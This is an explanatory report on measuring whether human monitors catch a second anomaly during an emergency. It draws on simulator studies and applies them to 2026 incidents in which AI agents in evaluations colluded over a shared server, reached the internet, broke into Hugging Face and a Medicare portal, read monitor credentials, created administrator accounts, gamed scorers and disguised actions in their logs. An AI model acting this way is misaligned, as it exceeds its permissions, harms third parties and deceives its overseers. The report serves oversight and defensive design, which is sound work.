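Comparing how well crews detect a second anomaly with and without a first emergency measures absorption in the first problem only if the second anomaly looks the same in both cases. Its indicators must work in every condition, and the first emergency must not change their readings. If the two faults share signs, the difference in detection also includes masking, where the first fault hides the second. To help separate the two effects, someone with no other task can watch a replay of the run with both events. If that person can't find the second anomaly either, its signs were too unclear. Crews can then repeat the test with a failed indicator to measure the effect of that failure separately.

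The rest of the procedure is mostly about preventing people from choosing a convenient answer afterwards.

1. Write down what counts as detection and what counts as a response, with a time limit for each based on how long the equipment can survive.
2. Assign crews to conditions at random, because people differ a good deal in how readily they leave a first task.
3. Start a clock when the fault begins. Record when its sign appears, when anyone first mentions or acts on it, and when the crew completes the required response.
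4. Use each surprise once per crew, and ask crews not to describe it to colleagues who haven't yet taken the test.
5. Ask people what they noticed only after the run, and keep their answers separate from the score.

An observer should count a fault as detected if the person either calls it out or takes an action that makes sense only if they have noticed it. In the varied-practice study, four pilots never called out the rudder or engine fault, perhaps because they were too busy, but every pilot said afterwards that they had noticed the aircraft becoming harder to control.

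An operation with few crews can test each crew twice by preparing two unexpected faults, A and B. Half the crews get A on a quiet run and B during an emergency, and the other half get B on the quiet run and A during the emergency. No crew meets the same fault twice, and each fault appears in both conditions. Half of each group should start with the quiet run. Crews will be more suspicious on their second run, so the first runs also need a separate analysis.

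Massaiu (2014), in *Extracting Human Reliability Information from Data Collected at Different Simulators*, recommends recording how much time a crew had to spare as well as whether it succeeded. The simplest version is

margin = 1 − time taken ÷ time available

If pump seals last 7 minutes and 20 seconds, a crew that finishes after two minutes has a margin of 0.73, meaning 73% of the available time is left. A crew that finishes after seven minutes has a margin of 0.05. Both pass, but the second would fail if it took over 20 seconds longer.

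The time available can also depend on how quickly the crew shuts down the reactor. Massaiu describes losses of feedwater in which the crews that shut it down fastest had about 90 minutes to start emergency cooling, while a crew that took 51 seconds had less than 30 minutes. Testers should therefore calculate the limit separately for each run.

### What a small test can prove

If every crew has the same chance p of missing the anomaly, the chance that n crews in a row all catch it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that a perfect result leaves open, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of p that makes this equal to 0.05:

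p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Crews tested, none missing | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

So even if all 14 crews in a study the size of Halden's caught the anomaly, the true rate could be nearly one in five. Claiming a rate below 5 per cent takes 59 crews without a miss, or 93 if one crew misses. (These are one-sided limits, which suit a claim that the rate is below some value. The two-sided interval for no misses in 14 runs up to 23 per cent.)

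A good operation can easily fail such a strict test. If its true miss rate is 1 per cent, it has only a 55 per cent chance of catching 59 faults in a row. Managers need to decide in advance what they will do after a single miss, or they will be tempted to find a reason to leave that crew out of the results.

Running the same few crews many times doesn't solve the problem, because their results go together. A rough correction for m trials per crew is

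effective number of trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between results from the same crew. With six crews, ten different faults each and an r of 0.2, 60 trials count for about 21. A perfect score would then leave a miss rate of up to about 13 per cent open.

Showing that an emergency makes crews more likely to miss a fault also takes more crews than most sites have. If the true miss rates were 10 per cent on a quiet run and 40 per cent in an emergency, a tester would need about 32 different crews in each condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a statistically reliable difference. Comparing how quickly the same crews notice faults in both conditions usually takes fewer crews, and several sites with the same equipment can pool their results.

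Ordinary successes, however many, are no evidence of how often crews would miss a masked second anomaly, which may be a hundred times as easy to miss. Massaiu mentions simulator studies from the late 1980s with 1,600 opportunities for error and no significant deviations. The formula gives an error rate below 0.2 per cent, but only for the tasks and conditions in those studies.

### Crews who expect trouble

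One objection to all simulator tests is that people in a simulator expect something to break. Inside Science reports that pilots in training can often guess what is coming from the pattern of the session. That matters because airline pilots in a study by Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) recovered less well from a stall when it surprised them than when they expected it.

Crews expect faults in a drill, which probably makes most drill results too good, so a miss is more informative than a catch. But simulators can also make people do worse. Pilots may have started the COOL procedure too early because they knew the experimenters wanted to see it, and an unfamiliar simulator can slow down a crew that would do well on its own equipment. The real miss rate may therefore be lower than the rate in drills.

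Including runs with no second fault helps. Continuing a run after the crew has found the fault also helps, because finding it then doesn't become a signal to relax. Crews will still expect trouble more than they would on a normal shift, though an unannounced drill reduces the difference. The safest way to run one is to add a second fault to a simulator session that the crew believes has another purpose, such as practising a new procedure.

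Running these tests on a live system is much riskier. An operator might respond to a false reading by shutting down healthy equipment, or might later dismiss a real alarm as another drill. If a site tests live, the false signal must not reach any automatic control, and someone outside the crew must watch the true reading and have the authority to stop the test immediately. The site should tell staff in general terms that such tests happen, and should never run one during a real emergency.

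A site can estimate how much expecting a fault improves crews' results by giving the same fault to some crews unannounced and to others in an announced drill. If 4 of 10 unwarned crews miss it and 1 of 10 warned crews does, the warning may be much of the reason the warned crews did better, though a gap that large would arise fairly often by chance with so few crews. Repeating the comparison six months later with a new fault would add data and show whether any benefit of training had lasted.

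## Applying these steps to people who monitor AI systems

AI companies now need people to watch their systems, much as a plant needs operators. An AI *agent* is a language model that works through a task in steps, using software tools such as a command line or a web browser. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, two American AI developers, got into other organisations' computers during tests, and both companies were slow to find out. The reports on these incidents have the usual weaknesses of accident reports, but they include dates for what the agents did and when people noticed.

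### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some of them used a shared software server to leave each other messages and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The trouble had started two months earlier. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent in a training run asked other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had found a way onto the internet through the server, and around then an internal team saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

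Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use caused a server outage. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the server. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, and early on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents were back on the internet. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

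The outage and the compromised server were the first emergency on 5 July. The second anomaly was that agents were working together, and they could continue after the repair. OpenAI reports that the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". It does not say that responders were too absorbed in the outage to notice.

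Absorption is only one possible explanation. The responders to the June alert had already identified the message board, but that information may not have reached the people leading the response in July. OpenAI also says that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A team looking for a software flaw had found one and may have thought it explained everything.

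The June alert was a different kind of failure, because people noticed the activity and decided it could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this and the May sighting as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. On 6 July, for example, the rebuilt server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. They look ominous now, but three failed requests would have been easy to overlook, or to take as evidence that the repair was working.

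### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The alert that finally led to the discovery was not about Hugging Face. It concerned unusual activity by agents inside OpenAI's own systems. These are the main events that followed, in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | Security tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents steal access tokens and read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of an underlying machine |
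| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 00:55 the next day | Responders delete the administrator account |

The agents did most of this damage between the alert and the first attempt to stop them. The secrets they read included credentials for the security tool's sensors. Unlike a broken pump, which can burn through the cable that carries its alarm, an AI agent can search for the password to the alarm system.

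On the same day, agents in a separate run, running on a different model, found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. A team trying to contain one group of agents has to look for this sort of second anomaly. Stopping the first group would not have removed the keys.

It was also hard to be sure that everything had stopped. By 23 July, the company's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible for the attack. On 29 July they found and shut down another version, which had been generating little traffic.

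Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the breach until 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation.

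### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's incidents

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past restrictions on an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later. The Australian government said the agent had not accessed anyone's medical data.

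Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays the company's account, dates the discovery to mid-August, during a review of earlier training and evaluation runs conducted after the Hugging Face attack. Responders had been working on that attack for about three weeks by then. The case therefore supports searching beyond the runs already under suspicion and starting that search early.

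The warning took another month to reach Australia. OpenAI emailed a public inbox on 10 September, and according to press reports relayed by Bot Mutiny, staff checked that inbox once a day. The agency that runs the site read the email on 11 September and told the national signals intelligence agency on 15 September. Organisations, like control tower staff, need to send urgent warnings to a named person who can act on them.

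Anthropic's incidents came to light because OpenAI had disclosed its own. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents. A contractor's test environment had internet access by mistake. According to Anthropic's reply to earlier questions, cited in a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a critic of the company in the US Congress, the first incident happened in April and Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

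| Incident | Agents acted | Someone noticed | Developer understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board at OpenAI | From 12 May | About 26 May, and again on 27 June | Response leaders still unaware on 5 and 6 July |
| Control of OpenAI's software server | From 26 June | Alert on 27 June | 5 July |
| Hugging Face breach | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 20 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | Mid-August |
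| Anthropic's three incidents | From April | Review began 23 July | Reported 30 July |

The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is a reasonable criticism of the monitoring in place at the time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the investigation, and says that Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

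Sampling works badly for rare events. If three of a company's transcripts contain a break-in and it reviews a 5 per cent sample, the chance of seeing at least one of the three is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. If 700 agents take part in the same attack, a 1 per cent sample would almost certainly include at least one of them, but a review a week later would be too late to stop the attack.

### More records than people can read

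Two researchers from METR, which assesses the risks of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the attack at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in a little over five days. Roughly 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own response, so it can't show what responders noticed or why.

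That is about nine messages a minute, day and night. The Milford Haven refinery had 25 alarms a minute, but only for 11 minutes. If each person read four messages a minute, keeping up would take more than two people reading without a break. Wijk and colleagues also found many entries hard to interpret without extensive context.

The agents' full transcripts are longer still, often many millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes). If a token is about three quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute needs 50 hours to read a million tokens. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and six days on site, so they used AI agents to do most of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000.

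The reviewing agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. A reviewer built on the same model as the agents it watches could share their blind spots, so it may not be an independent check. A different model would be a better choice, though two models trained in similar ways may still miss the same things.

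Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives a more encouraging account of AI assistance. Software that uses language models to sort security signals first raised the alarm. AI agents then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. By the company's own estimate, people would usually have taken days. This shows how useful software can be for putting a long record in order.

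The commercial models the analysts tried first refused to process the attack data, because the models' safeguards couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The team switched to a model it could run on its own machines. An incident team should test its analysis software on realistic attack records beforehand, so that it doesn't first discover such a refusal during an emergency.

### People who judge the flags

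Software can reduce how much people have to read by flagging only what looks wrong, but someone still has to judge the flags. Anthropic had this problem with its training environments, the practice tasks on which it trains models. By spring 2026, it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Each flagged environment needed a human decision, and faults accumulated faster than the company could filter or fix them. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments.

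Anthropic also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use longer. It gives no rate for these mistakes, and the reviewers were not responding to a live emergency. Still, people who see many false alerts learn to expect another, as the base-rate calculation suggests. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. Having someone else recheck a random sample of dismissals would also help, since otherwise nobody learns which ones were wrong.

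The number of agents one person can watch depends on how often they raise flags:

agents per person = 60 ÷ (flags per agent per hour × minutes to judge each flag)

In a hypothetical example, each agent raises one flag every 100 hours and a person needs six minutes to judge it. One person can then handle 60 ÷ (0.01 × 6), or 1,000 agents. If an incident makes flags ten times as common, and each takes 12 minutes to judge because the records are harder to interpret, the same person can handle only 50 agents. Staffing that is adequate on an ordinary day may therefore be far too low during an emergency.

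Another option is to let software approve or block routine actions. OpenAI offers a mode in which another model reviews actions that need elevated permissions, then blocks risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript OpenAI tested. Fewer requests reach a person this way, but a person who rarely gets one may come to trust the software too much.

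OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which reads agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its detection of this behaviour after studying the incident, so the incident is an easy test. The claim also covers only whether an alert would have appeared, not whether people would have stopped the run. On 27 June, people investigated an alert and the run continued.

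Under a new rule, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This shifts the burden of proof from those who want to stop the activity to those who want to continue it. The rule's weak point is the word "conclusively", because a tired responder can find a reason to call an alert false.

None of these accounts describes an experiment, so they don't show how often people miss a second anomaly. A company could measure this with the four-condition test, using a simulated incident and a harmless planted fault.

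### What changes when the system is a group of agents

Watch lists and independent watchers need very little adaptation. The main differences concern speed, numbers and whether the fault has a purpose.

Agents can act faster than people can meet to discuss what the agents are doing. On 26 June, OpenAI's agents obtained administrator access at 20:15 and created their first administrator account 13 minutes later. At Hugging Face, they went from running commands on one machine to having high-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something, and then allows 30 minutes for a decision. A decision within an hour would have come in time to protect the secrets that agents read on 19 July, but much too late to prevent the new account in June.

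Agents are also likely to fail together. Across many attempts, no model had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of those 198 were probably impossible. They made up 22 per cent of all tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Agents that couldn't succeed honestly all had the same reason to look for a way to cheat.

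They also drew each other into the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time quickly joined. So when one agent misbehaves, responders should suspect every agent with the same model, task or credentials, much as the loss of oil in one engine over the sea was evidence about the other two. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each task can be solved before they begin. Removing impossible tasks addresses the shared cause, and probably does more good than watching the agents more closely.

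Unlike valves and pumps, agents leave text records, which helps people monitor them. OpenAI found that its models' written reasoning often explicitly described trying to fool the automatic scorer. But the records aren't fully reliable. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contained actions that an agent had disguised. The disguises they found were small tests and easy to spot, but they could have missed subtler ones. A log that agents can alter should not be the only indicator of anything important.

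An evaluation is usually easier to stop than a plant. A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, while the main loss from pausing an evaluation is time and computing power. Monitors therefore have reason to stop an evaluation early, even on weak evidence. An agent that runs a customer's business systems may be harder to stop safely, and credentials an agent has already copied will still work after it stops.

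Another difference from equipment faults is that an attacker, or an agent trying to avoid interruption, could deliberately create a noisy problem in one place to keep attention away from another. Hugging Face's analysts had to separate real damage from decoy activity. OpenAI found little evidence that its agents were trying to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to the automatic scorer, so its case does not show a diversion aimed at the responders.

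If some intrusions are diversions, a second intrusion is more likely on the same day as the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious intrusion begins on one day in 1,000. If intrusions were independent, the chance of another beginning on the same day would be 0.1 per cent. If one intrusion in ten is a diversion for another, the chance is about 10 per cent, a hundred times as high. When a conspicuous incident occurs, a team facing a possible attacker should therefore also check the parts of the system that have raised no alerts. It should vary the exact times of its checks, because an attacker may learn a fixed schedule.

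### An incident team at work

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has 2,000 agents running in several evaluations. At 02:00, a monitor flags 200 agents in run A for contacting a server they should not be able to reach. Three responders start containing run A, which is the first emergency. A fourth person, the watcher, stays out of that work and checks everything else on a separate display.

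The watch list has four conditions.

| What must hold | Two separate indicators | Time to harm | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents connect only to approved addresses | Firewall record; traffic leaving the building | 1 minute | Software blocks everything else |
| Nobody creates an administrator credential | Identity system's log; comparison with a saved list of accounts | 13 minutes | Software refuses all new ones during an incident |
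| Every agent's log keeps arriving | Count of agents sending logs; test entry that the watcher reads back | 45 minutes | Watcher checks every 10 minutes |
| Only approved agents are running | Scheduler's list; processor use on each machine | 60 minutes | Watcher checks every 15 minutes |

The 13 minutes comes from OpenAI's June timeline, and the other times are guesses. A response takes up to 30 minutes. For the logs, 10 minutes between checks, a one-minute delay before the sign appears and a 30-minute response add up to 41 minutes, just inside the 45-minute limit. For unapproved agents, 15 minutes between checks, a five-minute delay and a 30-minute response add up to 50 minutes, inside the 60-minute limit.

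Software has to enforce the first two conditions, because even if the watcher noticed a violation immediately, the harm would occur before they could respond. Every 15 minutes, the watcher checks that the software is still enforcing them by trying a forbidden connection and requesting a test account. If each check takes a minute, the whole list takes 18 minutes an hour, which leaves the watcher enough time to investigate anything odd.

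At 02:12, an agent in run B asks for a new administrator account. The software refuses and records the request. At 02:20, the watcher finds 40 agents in run B that are not on the approved list, and the processor readings confirm that they are active.

The responders think these are agents from run A that have restarted. That is a sensible guess, and it would make the 40 agents part of the first emergency. It is also easy to test, because the 40 agents should stop once run A is paused. The responders finish pausing run A at 02:22, but at 02:24 the 40 agents are still working. The watcher pauses run B at 02:25 without waiting for an explanation.

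If run B turns out to be harmless, a half-hour pause will have lost 20 agent-hours of work. Even if the chance of danger was only 1 per cent, the pause was worthwhile as long as the harm it could prevent was worse than losing 1,980 agent-hours, 99 times as much work. A break-in at another company could easily be worse than that.

Without the automatic limit, an agent could have had an administrator account by the time the watcher acted, and pausing run B would not have removed it. The responders therefore also revoke every credential that either run could have reached and search shared storage for anything the agents left behind. They save a copy of the records first, because a hasty clean-up could destroy evidence of a third group.

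The automatic limits should run on machines that the agents cannot reach, with credentials stored separately from everyone else's. They should also cover what happens when nobody answers. OpenAI is working on a system that ends an evaluation if the people it pages do not respond within a short time. Its three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, all came on weekends. No source says this affected the response, but it is a good reason to run at least one drill on a Sunday.

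A limit that operates during training may also teach a model to avoid the monitor instead of the forbidden action if the model earns less reward whenever the monitor blocks it. Anthropic modified its training monitor to reduce this risk. Its evaluation monitor blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

A company also cannot safely monitor only the models that looked dangerous in testing. Anthropic reported in a follow-up that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. The watch list should cover every agent with the access to do serious harm.

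### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, passed in 2024, will require providers to design *high-risk* AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include AI used in hiring and AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas or electricity.

The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. Under the article, they also need to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

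For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a change to the law in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. The Act generally does not cover research and testing before a system goes on the market, so Article 14 would probably not have applied to the internal evaluations behind the 2026 incidents.

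Even where it applies, the article doesn't limit how many agents one person may oversee, set a maximum time for stopping them, or require companies to test whether overseers notice a second anomaly during an emergency. A company could install a working stop button and still have nobody watching the right screen when the button is needed.
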